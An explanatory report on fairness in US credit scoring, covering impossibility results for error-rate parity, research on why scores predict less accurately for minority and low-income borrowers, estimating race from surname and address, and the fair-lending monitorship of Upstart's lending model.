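The second group has a higher false-alarm rate because it has more defaulters and fewer good payers. In catching more defaulters, the model also flags more good payers. A lender could lower the group's false-alarm rate to 6.7% and keep PPV at 0.5, but the model would then flag only about 47 good payers and 47 defaulters, missing 84% of the defaulters.

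As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, Alexandra Chouldechova used this formula in 2017 to prove that no model can have equal PPV, equal false-alarm rates and equal missed-default rates in two groups with different default rates, unless it predicts perfectly.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for the forecasts themselves, before any cut-off is applied. They considered three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average forecast for good payers in both groups, and the same average forecast for defaulters in both groups. A model can meet all three only if the groups default at the same rate or it predicts perfectly.

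A short argument shows why. Call the average forecast *x* for good payers and *y* for defaulters. If the model is calibrated, the average forecast over the whole group equals its default rate:

*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is too, so *p* must also be the same. The only exception is a perfect model, with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1.

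### Making an approval mean the same thing

A lender might give up equal error rates and aim instead for predictive parity, in which the same share of approved applicants would default in each group and the same share of refused applicants would have repaid. Calibrated scores don't guarantee this, because a single cut-off can leave groups with different default rates among approved borrowers, as in the hypothetical case that Coots and colleagues describe.

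Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, worked out the most accurate rule that achieves predictive parity and tried it on the Federal Reserve data for white and Black people. They compared it with the most accurate rule overall, which approves anyone more likely than not to repay.

| | White, most accurate rule | Black, most accurate rule | White, predictive parity | Black, predictive parity |
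|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who default | 9% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 20% | 13% | 23% | 23% |
| Approval rate | 79% | 32% | 78% | 16% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 26% | 7% | 56% |
| Missed-default rate | 30% | 10% | 30% | 2% |

The first two rows come from Benger and Ligett. The other rows are estimates based on those two, the Federal Reserve's 65.9% default rate for Black borrowers, and a default rate of about 24% for white borrowers. The published accuracy implies that white rate if white people make up 88% of the two groups combined, as they do in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026). Rounding in the inputs could shift the white missed-default rates by about five points.

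Predictive parity lowers overall accuracy only from 88.2% to 86.8%, but Black applicants bear most of the harm. To lower the default rate among approved Black applicants from 21% to 9%, the lender has to halve their approvals, and it then refuses more than half of the Black applicants who would have repaid.

The rule also makes the lender refuse some white applicants who are better risks than others it approves, because refused applicants must be equally likely to repay in both groups. Benger and Ligett show that no score cut-off can meet this requirement for the white group, so the rule needs some randomness. With several groups, such a rule may not exist.

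### The case for equal error rates, and the reply

Under the most accurate rule, a Black applicant who would repay had about a 26% chance of refusal, compared with about 5% for a white applicant who would repay. Applicants cannot control how often other people in their group default, and supporters of equal opportunity see this difference in refusal rates as the injustice that matters. Hardt and colleagues also argue that a lender using one cut-off has little reason to improve poor predictions for a small group, because the harm falls on people in that group who would repay but are refused. Under equal opportunity, the lender loses money from its poor predictions and can reduce that loss by collecting better data.

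The gap in error rates partly reflects different default rates and would remain even with perfect calibration. In the formula, the term *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.93 for Black borrowers and 0.31 for white ones, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the model is at fault. To close it, the lender would have to approve Black applicants at risk levels at which it refuses white applicants. It would need to know each applicant's race when it decides, but US rules bar lenders from using race in a scoring model. Some of the extra approvals would also go to people who then default and damage their credit records. Several papers, including *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, use the Federal Reserve tables to simulate such effects.

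Differences in default rates explain only part of the gap in false-alarm rates. Hardt and colleagues found that the scores also separate good payers from defaulters less well in minority groups than among white people, and a better model would refuse fewer good payers in those groups. A false-alarm rate reflects both causes. Calibration and equal error rates can also conflict. TransRisk was too lenient towards Black borrowers on average, so correcting its calibration would lead the lender to refuse more of them, including more who would have repaid.

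Hardt and colleagues show that tests using only race, score and repayment can miss differences in how a score works, a limit that affects both sides. They construct two imaginary worlds, in each of which 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. In the first, the score combines a real sign of reliability, such as past payments, with a marker of race, such as the language spoken at home. In the second, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs by race, and the score measures wealth. Many people would call the first score racial profiling and hesitate to say the same of the second. Yet race, score and repayment follow exactly the same pattern in both worlds, so no such test can tell them apart.

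The Federal Reserve could go further because it had its model's inputs, so it refitted the model using only white people. An input that predicts default only because it is a marker of race wouldn't help predict default within one race, so it should lose its weight in the refitted model. The scores and the gaps between predicted and actual default hardly changed, which suggests that the model's 19 inputs weren't proxies for race.

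The same method did detect a stand-in for age. When the staff refitted the model on people aged 40 or older, scores fell for people under 30 and rose for those 62 and over, which the staff traced to the length of the credit history. For people with clean records, dropping the average age of accounts from the model raised the scores of those under 30 by 5.4 points, but the average age of accounts also helps to predict default among people of the same age. The test covers only the staff's own model and the bureau data behind it, so a lender whose model uses other information would have to repeat the test.

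## Why scores predict less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants

Hardt and colleagues found that credit scores separate good payers from defaulters less well in minority groups, but they could not determine why from the Federal Reserve's tables. The scoring model may be badly built for a group, in which case a lender can retrain it. Alternatively, the group's credit records may contain less information about future default, so the lender would need better records.

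In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) tested both explanations on US mortgage applicants and attributed the weaker predictions to the applicants' credit records. They used TransUnion records of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to property deeds, data on mortgage lenders and a marketing file of names and addresses. They studied VantageScore 3.0, the predecessor of the version that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now accept.

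Blattner and Nelson defined low-income applicants as the quarter with the lowest incomes, as estimated by the credit bureau. They estimated the probability that a person belonged to each race from the spelling of the person's name, then adjusted it using the racial make-up of the places where the person had lived. They combined all minorities into one group, which puts Black and Asian applicants together even though the Federal Reserve had found the lowest average scores among Black people and the highest among Asian people. They checked the race and income labels against what borrowers had reported on about 40 million mortgages and found good agreement.

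### Following refused applicants through their other loans

A refused applicant has no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson used other debts to measure default. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one other loan or credit card, and about half had a car loan. An applicant counted as a defaulter if they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within 24 months of applying. Among approved applicants, this measure predicted mortgage default well. Counting a single missed card payment would have identified more of the people who later defaulted on a mortgage, but also many who never did.

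They also had to infer the refusals. They counted a mortgage lender's inquiry on the credit record as an application, and if no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters, they assumed the lender had refused it. This presumably misclassifies some people who changed their minds.

The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones. For minority applicants the gap is about 0.054, which means that out of every hundred pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, the score ranks roughly five more in the wrong order. R-squared, the share of the variation in default that a straight-line fit on the score explains, was 18% lower for minority applicants and 16% lower for low-income ones.

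The method is limited because a refused applicant who kept up with a car loan might still have fallen behind if they had also had a mortgage to pay.

### Borderline applicants and bank examinations

Blattner and Nelson's other method uses mortgages themselves. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 directs US regulators to encourage banks to lend in every part of their communities, including poorer areas. Regulators examine larger banks every two years and smaller ones every five, and they can block a merger or a new branch if a bank does badly. Banks therefore lend more in eligible areas shortly before an examination.

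Bank examination dates follow a fixed schedule, so they should have nothing to do with local demand for loans or local risk. Blattner and Nelson compared banks that were and were not facing an examination in the same place at the same time. Examinations lead banks to make extra loans to borderline applicants, whom they would normally narrowly refuse. If an examination leads to 10 extra loans and 3 extra defaults, the default rate of borderline applicants is 30%.

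The estimated default rates were 6.9% for borderline minority applicants and 6.3% for borderline non-minority applicants, so banks were applying about the same standard to both groups. Average default rates cannot show this, as Coots and colleagues' example of a lender with one cut-off illustrates.

In each group, borderline borrowers defaulted more often than the average approved borrower, by 1 to 6 percentage points. A larger gap indicates that the lender has better information about applicants, since a bank that approved people at random would find no gap.

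Some economists doubt that banks gain much from a late rush of lending, because examiners also look at loans made long before the examination. Blattner and Nelson reply that their method requires only that examined banks become more lenient relative to others, which their data show. The effect is weaker for low-income borrowers, for whom the F-statistic, a measure of how strongly the examinations shift lending, is 6.1, below the usual minimum of 10. The estimates also cover only refinancing loans in low- and moderate-income areas, so borderline applicants elsewhere may differ.

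### Modelling bias and data bias

Blattner and Nelson use "modelling bias" for cases where the records contain the information but the model fails to use it. This can happen because the law requires a single formula for groups whose defaults follow different patterns, or because a small group has little influence on the model's training. They use "data bias" for cases where the records themselves are less informative, for example because credit files are thin. In both terms, "bias" means less accurate forecasts, which need not be too high or too low on average for the group.

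To tell the two apart, they built their own models on 364,979 applicants, of whom 23% were minority and 28% low-income. One was a logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted facts, using 35 items from the credit record. The others were a random forest and XGBoost, both machine-learning models, using 219 items. These models were about as accurate as VantageScore 3.0 and, like it, were less accurate for minority and low-income applicants.

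| Change to the models | Effect on the accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| Train a separate model for each group | Virtually none |
| Give both groups equal weight in training | Virtually none |
| Replace logistic regression with machine learning | Little |
| Add records of payday loans | None |

Blattner and Nelson conclude that a given credit record means about the same thing in each group, so a lender gains little by giving each group its own formula. The separate models relied on much the same items in much the same way. With a flexible model, separate versions for each group might add nothing only because group membership can already be predicted from the other 219 items. But simple logistic regression predicts group membership less accurately, and using separate versions for each group did not improve its results either.

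The groups have different credit records, and some kinds of record are harder to score. The score's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The AUC was 0.82 for people with no past default and 0.72 for those who had once been 90 or more days late, and minority applicants were also about twice as likely to have been that late. Files that included a mortgage were easier to score.

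Blattner and Nelson then sorted applicants into nine types of credit file, based on the file's thickness, any past default and whether it included a mortgage. They assigned each type its average AUC across all applicants and calculated how large the gap between groups would be if only their mix of file types differed. The mix accounted for 0.025 of the 0.054 AUC gap for minority applicants, or 46%. In the other comparison, it accounted for 53%.

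They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it warrants caution because segment AUCs don't average to the overall AUC. A type of file can also have a low AUC just because the people in it have similar risks, even if their records are good.

Most of the remaining gap was among applicants with no past default, so the score is worse at predicting a first default for minority and low-income people. One possible cause is that they borrow more often from payday lenders, which don't report to the main credit bureaus. However, Blattner and Nelson obtained payday records from another bureau, and adding them to the models didn't narrow the gap. Another possible cause is that their incomes fluctuate more, which would make a first missed payment harder to predict. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because minority and low-income applicants with clean files defaulted more often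 than others with clean files, but that doesn't show that fluctuating income was the cause.

### How noise alone can look like bias

Blattner and Nelson's work may also explain why Black borrowers in the Federal Reserve's data defaulted more often than their scores predicted. In their simulations, a score with random error but no bias for or against anyone produces this pattern, provided the groups differ in underlying risk.

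In an invented example, low-risk people default 2% of the time and high-risk people 20%. In both groups, the score correctly classifies 80% of people as "good" or "bad".

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk people in the group | 10% | 30% |
| Default rate among people with a good score | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Default rate among people with a bad score | 7.5% | 13.4% |

The score has the same error rates in both groups. Group B still defaults more often at either score, because a larger share of its people with good scores are high-risk and a smaller share of its people with bad scores are low-risk. A more accurate score would shrink the gap in default rates at both scores. With a perfect score, people with good scores would default 2% of the time in either group.

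A gap in default rates between groups at the same score does not show that anyone built the score unfairly, and it doesn't measure how noisy the score is. A group's AUC is a better guide to noise because it stays the same when everyone in the group gets the same number of extra points.

### What equally precise scores would change

To find out how much the noise costs, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender's decision. Each applicant has a true creditworthiness, which the lender cannot see. The lender sees a credit score, *s*₁, and everything else in the application, such as the loan-to-value ratio, which the model rolls into one signal, *s*₂. Each signal equals the true value plus random noise. The lender's best estimate is

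*x* = (*h*₁*s*₁ + *h*₂*s*₂ + *h*₀*μ*) / (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₀).

Here *μ* is the average creditworthiness of the applicant's group. Each *h* is a precision (1 divided by a variance), so a noisy signal has a small *h*, and *h*₀ is large when members of the group are very similar. The lender approves everyone whose *x* is above a threshold.

A noisy score pulls the lender's estimate of a good applicant's creditworthiness down towards their group's average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender has only the score, and that the score's noise and true creditworthiness each have a standard deviation of 1. An applicant who scores 2 points above the group average gets an estimate 1 point above it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2 instead, the same score gives an estimate only 0.34 points above the average, which may not reach the lender's threshold.

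Blattner and Nelson estimate that the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. They chose their model's values so that simulated applicants matched real ones in approval rates, average scores, default rates and the default rates of borderline borrowers. The model implies a 5% gap in AUC between minority and other applicants, near the 7% they had measured from applicants' other loans. For low-income applicants, it implies a 10% gap, compared with a measured 9%.

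True risk also varied less among minority and low-income applicants. This by itself lowers AUC, so a raw AUC gap reflects more than noise.

Blattner and Nelson then reran the lending decisions after making the score as precise for each disadvantaged group as for its comparison group, leaving everyone's true risk unchanged.

| | Minority applicants | Low-income applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate at present | About 35% | About 35% |
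| Approval rate of the comparison group | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Change with an equally precise score | +8 percentage points | +0.8 percentage points |

Making scores equally precise across groups closes about half of the approval gap for minority applicants. Nearly half of the gain comes from fewer wrongful refusals, which are refusals of people whom a lender that knew their exact risk would have approved. The approval rate for low-income applicants hardly changes, although equal precision can halve the disparities for disadvantaged groups according to the paper's abstract. More precise scores also lead lenders to refuse low-income applicants they now approve by mistake, which offsets most of the gain.

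Blattner and Nelson also removed all the information except the score. This made wrongful refusals more unequal between the groups, so the other facts in an application already make up for some of the score's weakness.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. In the model, lenders break even, lose 40% of the loan on each default, and compete only over whom to approve, because interest rates don't vary. They also know how noisy the score is for each applicant's group. Real US lenders are not allowed to use race in that way, although they can see when an applicant's credit file is thin.

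### A machine-learning model that beats the score

*Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It used quarterly records for a random sample of a million households from Experian, another credit bureau, to train a model that averages the forecasts of a neural network and boosted decision trees. The model uses 79 facts from the credit record and, like commercial scores, leaves out age, address and income. It also predicts the same outcome as commercial scores, a payment 90 or more days late on any debt within two years. For each quarter, Albanesi and Vamossy tested a model trained on data from two years earlier, so the training data did not include the outcomes it had to predict.

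Albanesi and Vamossy's model had an average AUC of about 0.91 from 2006 to 2016, compared with about 0.85 for a widely used commercial score. They then sorted people into the industry's five risk categories, once by the score and once by their model, keeping each category the same size.

| Category by credit score | Share of people | Placed in another category by the model | Actual default rate |
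|---|---|---|---|
| Deep subprime (300–499) | 6.0% | 55% | 68% |
| Subprime (500–600) | 20.1% | 47% | 44% |
| Near prime (601–660) | 14.0% | 70% | 22% |
| Prime (661–780) | 36.3% | 34% | 6% |
| Super prime (781–850) | 23.6% | 26% | 1% |

The two methods disagree about 41% of people, and the default rates favour the model. Among near-prime borrowers, 35% of those the model moved down to subprime defaulted, compared with 18% of those it left in place and 7% of those it moved up to prime. The 70% figure sounds worse than it is because near prime is a narrow category between two others, so a small change in rank can move a borrower out of it.

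The gains in accuracy were largest where the score had been weakest:

| Group | AUC of the score | AUC of the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-income fifth | 0.735 | 0.855 | 0.120 |
| Higher incomes | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.041 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 | 0.057 |
| 30 or older | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.048 |
| Mostly minority ZIP codes | 0.802 | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Other ZIP codes | 0.864 | 0.910 | 0.046 |

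Albanesi and Vamossy used Experian's income estimates, which draw on tax data. They counted someone as minority if more than half the people in their ZIP code were Black or Hispanic. They had a better measure of race for mortgage borrowers, whose records they matched to federal mortgage data in which borrowers report their race.

They trace the gains to how the model handles poor-quality files. For minority ZIP codes, the score's AUC was 0.77 on thin files and 0.88 on thick ones, while the model's was 0.87 and 0.90. They also calculated that if people in minority ZIP codes had the same mix of thin and thick files as everyone else, the score's AUC for them would rise by 0.019 and the model's by 0.004. Part of the reason may be that the score gives much more weight than the model does to the length of a credit history, the mix of credit types and recent applications for credit.

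The model also changes people's places in the ranking. People in the lowest-income fifth who went on to repay moved up by about 6 percentiles, which Albanesi and Vamossy equate to 33 points on the credit score. Those who went on to default moved down by only 0.7 percentiles, the sum of the coefficients that apply to them in the same paper's regression (0.05 + 6.07 − 6.39 − 0.44). Albanesi and Vamossy give the fall as about 7, and *Credit Scores and Inequality Across the Life Cycle* (Albanesi, 2025) repeats that figure. But 7 is roughly how much the model widens the gap between low-income people who repay and those who default. The wider gap is still a useful improvement, but it comes almost entirely from moving up the people who repay.

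### Where the two studies disagree

Albanesi and Vamossy's findings overlap a good deal with Blattner and Nelson's, although Albanesi and Vamossy present them as contrary. Both papers find that commercial scores are less accurate for minority and low-income people. Both also find that the same facts predict default in much the same way in every group, and that disadvantaged groups have more of the credit files for which scores are inaccurate. In both papers, the accuracy gap remains with machine learning. Even with the new model, the AUC is 0.029 lower in mostly minority ZIP codes than elsewhere and 0.053 lower for the lowest-income fifth than for everyone else.

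Part of the dispute comes from confusing higher accuracy for a group with a smaller accuracy gap between groups. A lender can make a model more accurate for one group without closing the gap, and the gap can close only because accuracy falls for everyone else. The new model ranks people in minority ZIP codes more accurately (0.881) than the old score ranks people in other ZIP codes (0.864). For an applicant who would repay but might be wrongly refused, that improvement matters more than the remaining gap.

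Whether a gap has narrowed can also depend on how one measures it. The score puts 17.6% of pairs in the wrong order for people under 30 and 13.5% for older people, so the error rate is 30% higher for the younger group. With the new model, the rates are 11.9% and 8.7%, a difference of 37%. The gap therefore shrank slightly in AUC points but grew in proportion.

Researchers still disagree about whether better models can fix the problem. Blattner and Nelson wrote that more advanced prediction technology cannot, because their machine-learning models were no more accurate than VantageScore and left the gaps in place. Albanesi and Vamossy's model is clearly more accurate than the score, and it more than halves the gap between minority and other ZIP codes, from 0.062 to 0.029.

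The most likely explanation is that the two studies tested different people. Blattner and Nelson studied mortgage applicants, while Albanesi and Vamossy studied everyone with a credit record, including people already behind on their debts. Albanesi and Vamossy's model improves predictions most for those people. In minority ZIP codes, it raises the AUC from 0.63 to 0.85 for residents with late payments on record and from 0.74 to 0.81 for those who are up to date. About 27% of people in minority ZIP codes have late payments on record, compared with 16% elsewhere, and this difference alone would make the average gain larger in minority areas. Few people who are behind on their debts apply for a mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson's sample probably contained fewer of them.

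Albanesi and Vamossy's least encouraging result comes from the part of their data most similar to Blattner and Nelson's, a sample matched to federal mortgage records, where race is known. Relative to other mortgage borrowers, Black and Hispanic borrowers in this sample ranked about 1 percentile lower under the model than under the credit score. In the full sample, people in minority ZIP codes ranked about 1 percentile higher under the model. Albanesi and Vamossy suggest that having a mortgage raises a person's credit score more than it should, and that their model corrects for this. The matched-sample result concerns rank, not accuracy, so it doesn't contradict the AUC table. But a mortgage lender that adopted the model shouldn't expect its minority applicants to rank higher.

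The two papers also used different commercial scores, years and definitions of default. The cleanest test would be to run both sets of models on the same applicants and compare each group's AUC.

Albanesi concludes that lenders may not need more data to predict default better if their model is good enough. The gains in the table are consistent with this, but they don't rule out a benefit from more data. Albanesi and Vamossy accept in their joint paper that information better suited to young, low-income and minority borrowers could further improve accuracy for them.

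### Recorded race and the early years of a credit file

Much better data on race have since appeared. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) links credit records to census answers and tax returns for more than 25 million people. The data include each person's self-reported race and their parents' income.

Their results weaken the simplest version of the thin-file explanation. By age 30, 94% of Black people had a credit file, slightly more than the 91% for the whole population, and Black people averaged 10 accounts compared with 11 for white people. Late payments differed much more. In the previous four years, 73% of Black people had been 90 or more days late on a payment, compared with 36% of white people. Many of these debts were small. The most common were unpaid bills sent to debt collectors, mostly for phone, television, electricity and gas, with an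 average balance of about $984.

Bakker and colleagues then adjusted the Black sample, one factor at a time, to match the white one. Matching people's histories as authorised users, who can borrow on someone else's card, explained 12% of the gap in scores. Matching the age and type of their first account added almost nothing, and matching late payments explained another 65%. These results concern the gap in average scores, not accuracy, so they don't overturn Blattner and Nelson's calculation. But they suggest that, for race, past defaults matter more than the number of accounts. This may not hold for income, since Albanesi and Vamossy classed 93% of the lowest-income fifth as having thin files, against 39% of everyone else.

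The age pattern also supports the idea that short credit records cause errors. At 25, Black people were 23% more likely to fall 90 days behind than white people of the same age with the same score. The difference had narrowed by age 30, as scores reflected more of each person's payment history, but it never disappeared.

When Bakker and colleagues used ZIP codes as a stand-in for race, they reproduced VantageScore's finding that its score treats all groups alike, but when they used recorded race, they found differences between groups. Albanesi and Vamossy's main results also rely on ZIP codes, so the real accuracy gaps by race could be larger than their table shows, for both the score and the new model.

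In the 2021 version of their paper, Blattner and Nelson found that minority mortgage applicants defaulted more often than others with the same score, and they attributed the difference to noise. According to Bakker and colleagues, a 2024 version finds no sign of such a difference. The later version also reports that thin files group minority borrowers who have sound payment histories with riskier people.

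### Uncertain forecasts and new lending

Some lenders let a model decide clear cases and send uncertain ones to a human reviewer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that groups with incomplete or noisy credit histories would then more often face extra reviews or get no decision from the model. If the model is also miscalibrated for a group, some of that uncertainty comes from a fault in the model that the lender could correct. This is an argument rather than a measured result, but a lender can check it by counting how often it sends each group for review.

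Blattner and Nelson warn that the problem can perpetuate itself, because people whom lenders refuse have fewer chances to build a credit record, so their next score is no more reliable than the last. According to Stanford's business school, Blattner suggests that lenders run experiments in which they approve some people with fairly low scores and see who repays. Some online lenders already do this. Such an experiment would show a lender how people it would normally refuse repay, without relying on their car loans or on the timing of bank examinations. The lender would have to accept some extra defaults, and the borrowers who defaulted would have worse credit records.

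## Testing by race without recorded race: the Upstart lending model

Bakker and colleagues could compare groups by recorded race because they had census answers. A US lender normally has recorded race only for its mortgage applicants. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires nearly every mortgage lender to report each application, including the applicant's race, sex and income and the lender's decision, which lets outsiders look for discrimination. For most other loans, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking about race, because a lender that doesn't know an applicant's race can't easily hold it against them. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a chapter of its examination manual, lists a few exceptions, such as a lender's test of its own compliance.

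The ban on recording race makes it hard to compare a model's error rates across racial groups. A company that makes car or personal loans knows which borrowers repaid, but it has to guess each borrower's race, and wrong guesses distort the gap it measures between groups.

### Estimating race from surname and address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census data on how common a surname is in each racial group and on where each group lives. For an applicant with surname *s* in neighbourhood *g*, the probability of belonging to race *r* is

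P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r*) × P(*s* | *r*) × P(*g* | *r*) / (the sum of the same product over all races).

P(*r*) is the group's share of the population, P(*s* | *r*) is the share of the group with that surname, and P(*g* | *r*) is the share of the group living in that neighbourhood. Multiplying the last two assumes that, within a race, people with a given surname are spread across neighbourhoods like everyone else. Here is one invented applicant, in a country with three groups:

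| Invented figures | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| People with the surname, per 100,000 in the group | 200 | 600 | 20 |
| People in the neighbourhood, per 100,000 in the group | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Product of the three rows | 130 | 450 | 8 |
| Estimated probability | 22% | 77% | 1% |

The surname is three times as common among Black people as among white people, but there are so many more white people that the surname alone would make the applicant 58% likely to be white. Adding the neighbourhood makes the applicant more likely to be Black than white.

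The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, has used BISG in its supervision of lenders and tested it on mortgage applicants who had reported their race. The CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) calls the combined estimate more accurate than one based on surname or address alone. It is still a poor guide to any one person's race. If a lender labelled every applicant like the invented one as Black, it would be wrong about nearly one in four. Marc Elliott of the research organisation RAND, who helped to create BISG, told Auto Finance News that it was meant for comparing large groups, which is easier than deciding whether a particular person is Black.

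### Two ways to use the probabilities

An analyst can assign each applicant to their most likely racial group, or split each applicant between groups in proportion to the probability of belonging to each. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, explain why both methods can give the wrong gap in approval rates, no matter how many applicants there are.

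Suppose a lender approves 80% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. Its adverse impact ratio, the Black approval rate divided by the white one, is then 0.63. The lender doesn't know any applicant's race, but the applicants' names and addresses fall into two types.

| Invented figures | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of being Black | 80% | 10% |
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
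| Black and white applicants (unknown to the lender) | 800 and 200 | 100 and 900 |
| Approved | 560 | 770 |

If the lender labels every type A applicant Black and every type B applicant white, it measures approval rates of 56% and 77%, a ratio of 0.73. If it instead weights applicants by probability, each type A applicant counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. The approval rates are then 58% and 73%, a ratio of 0.80. Both methods mix the two groups' outcomes, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

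Assigning people to groups can also exaggerate a gap. Correctly labelled Black applicants tend to live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If they are poorer than the Black applicants mislabelled as white, the measured approval rate for Black applicants will be too low. Some analysts keep only people whose probability of belonging to a group exceeds a cut-off, and then the direction of the error depends on the cut-off.

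Weighting measures the approval gap correctly only if race has no link with approval among people with the same surname and neighbourhood. If lenders refuse the Black applicants in such a group more often, weighting spreads those refusals over both races. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of small-business loans in which weighted BISG showed an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, while race estimates based on images showed a gap of 2.3 points.

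### Drawing a line through the approval rates

Fisher and colleagues use the probabilities in a regression instead. In the invented example, the approval rate falls from 77% among people with a 10% probability of being Black to 56% among those with an 80% probability, or 3 points for every 10. Extending the line gives 80% at a probability of 0 and 50% at a probability of 1, which are the true rates. With several races, least squares fits the same relationship:

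approvedᵢ = Σᵣ *φ*ᵢᵣ *β*ᵣ + error,

where approvedᵢ is 1 or 0, *φ*ᵢᵣ is the estimated probability that applicant *i* belongs to race *r*, and *β*ᵣ is that race's approval rate.

The method works only if the probabilities are calibrated for the lender's own applicants and if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated to approval among people of the same race. The second assumption is less plausible, since neighbourhoods differ in income. In one of Fisher and colleagues' simulations, where living in a certain area directly changed an applicant's chance of approval, the regression did worse than the cruder methods once that effect reached about 30 percentage points. An analyst can use the surname alone, but the estimates become noisier.

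The researchers tested the regression on 54,248 applications for home-purchase mortgages in the Los Angeles area in 2023. These records include race and neighbourhood but no surnames, so they drew a random surname for each applicant based on race and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The true Black–white ratio was 86.9%. Weighting, with the region's general racial mix as P(*r*), had a root-mean-square error of 10.6 percentage points. The regression, with a racial mix adjusted to the applicants' incomes, had an error of 2.2 points.

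The weighting error made the gap look smaller, so the typical estimate would have been around 97%. A lender that investigates ratios below 90% would have seen no reason to look further.

Part of the improvement comes from the more accurate racial mix. Hispanic people were 45% of the region but only 17% of the applicants, and the income adjustment lowered the assumed share to 26%. The random surnames also fit the regression's assumption by design, but real surnames may not.

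The paper covers only approvals. A lender could estimate false-alarm rates by running the same regression on borrowers who repaid, but it would first need to correct the race probabilities. If about 66% of Black people and 24% of white people default, as under the Federal Reserve's broadest definition, 64% of the type A borrowers who repaid are Black, not 80%.

### How Upstart came to have a monitor

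Upstart runs a consumer lending platform and supplies the AI model that its partner banks use. The model predicts how likely each applicant is to default, or to repay early and so pay less interest. A pricing program turns these predictions into an interest rate, and the applicant is refused a loan if that rate exceeds the maximum of every bank that would otherwise lend to them. A gap between groups can therefore appear in refusals at a bank with a low maximum rate and in interest rates at a bank with a high one.

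Upstart's model also uses education data, such as the typical income of graduates of the applicant's college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders using such data charged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges more. Upstart disputed this. That December it signed an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights organisation. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the law firm Relman Colfax was appointed as a neutral monitor to test the model's lending outcomes. Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and the statistician Bernard Siskin helped with the tests.

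Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-test scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It adjusted the incomes so that colleges where one minority group makes up at least 80% of students had the same average as the others. Relman Colfax did not test the effect of these changes, so its findings don't settle the original complaint.

### Approval rates by estimated race

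Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes the method, and reports with the same title followed in 2022 and 2024. The monitor examined people who applied in the first quarter of 2021 and met at least one bank's minimum requirements, so that any gap would come from Upstart's model rather than the banks' own rules. It assigned everyone the same loan amount and term and applied the limits of one large partner bank. It estimated sex from first names and race with BISG, weighting by probability. It did not test results for American Indian or multiracial applicants because BISG is too unreliable for them.

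Relman Colfax, the monitor, considered a disparity large enough to investigate if the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90. It chose this threshold over the less strict 0.80 rule of thumb from employment cases because a lender can change an automated model and measure the result far more easily than an employer can rework a hiring test.

| Adverse impact ratio | First quarter of 2021 | First quarter of 2022 (Upstart's figures) |
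|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | Below 0.90 | Below 0.90 |
| Hispanic applicants | Favourable | Slightly adverse, not below 0.90 |
| Women | Slightly adverse, not below 0.90 | Slightly adverse, not below 0.90 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander applicants | Favourable | No adverse gap reported |
| Applicants aged 62 or older | Favourable | No adverse gap reported |

The public reports leave out the exact ratios to protect Upstart's commercial information, so a reader can't tell whether the ratio for Black applicants was 0.89 or 0.60. The true ratio was probably lower than the one the monitor measured, because weighting by BISG tends to make gaps look smaller than they are.

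To compare interest rates, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' average rates by the standard deviation across all applicants, and investigated only if the result was above 0.30. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher rates, but none of the gaps reached that level. The joint announcement, *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (Student Borrower Protection Center, 2024), summarizes this as a finding of no pricing disparities.

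Relman Colfax also checked whether any of the model's inputs served as a proxy for race. It found no sign that any single input did, but it could not rule out that the model combined several inputs into a proxy.

The monitor compared approval rates without adjusting for creditworthiness because it wanted to find out whether a different model could do the same job with a smaller gap. Adjusting for the current model's own inputs would have hidden the answer. The monitor stressed that the gap alone did not show a violation of the law, and that it often finds a gap this large in at least one group when testing other credit models.

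### The search for a less discriminatory model

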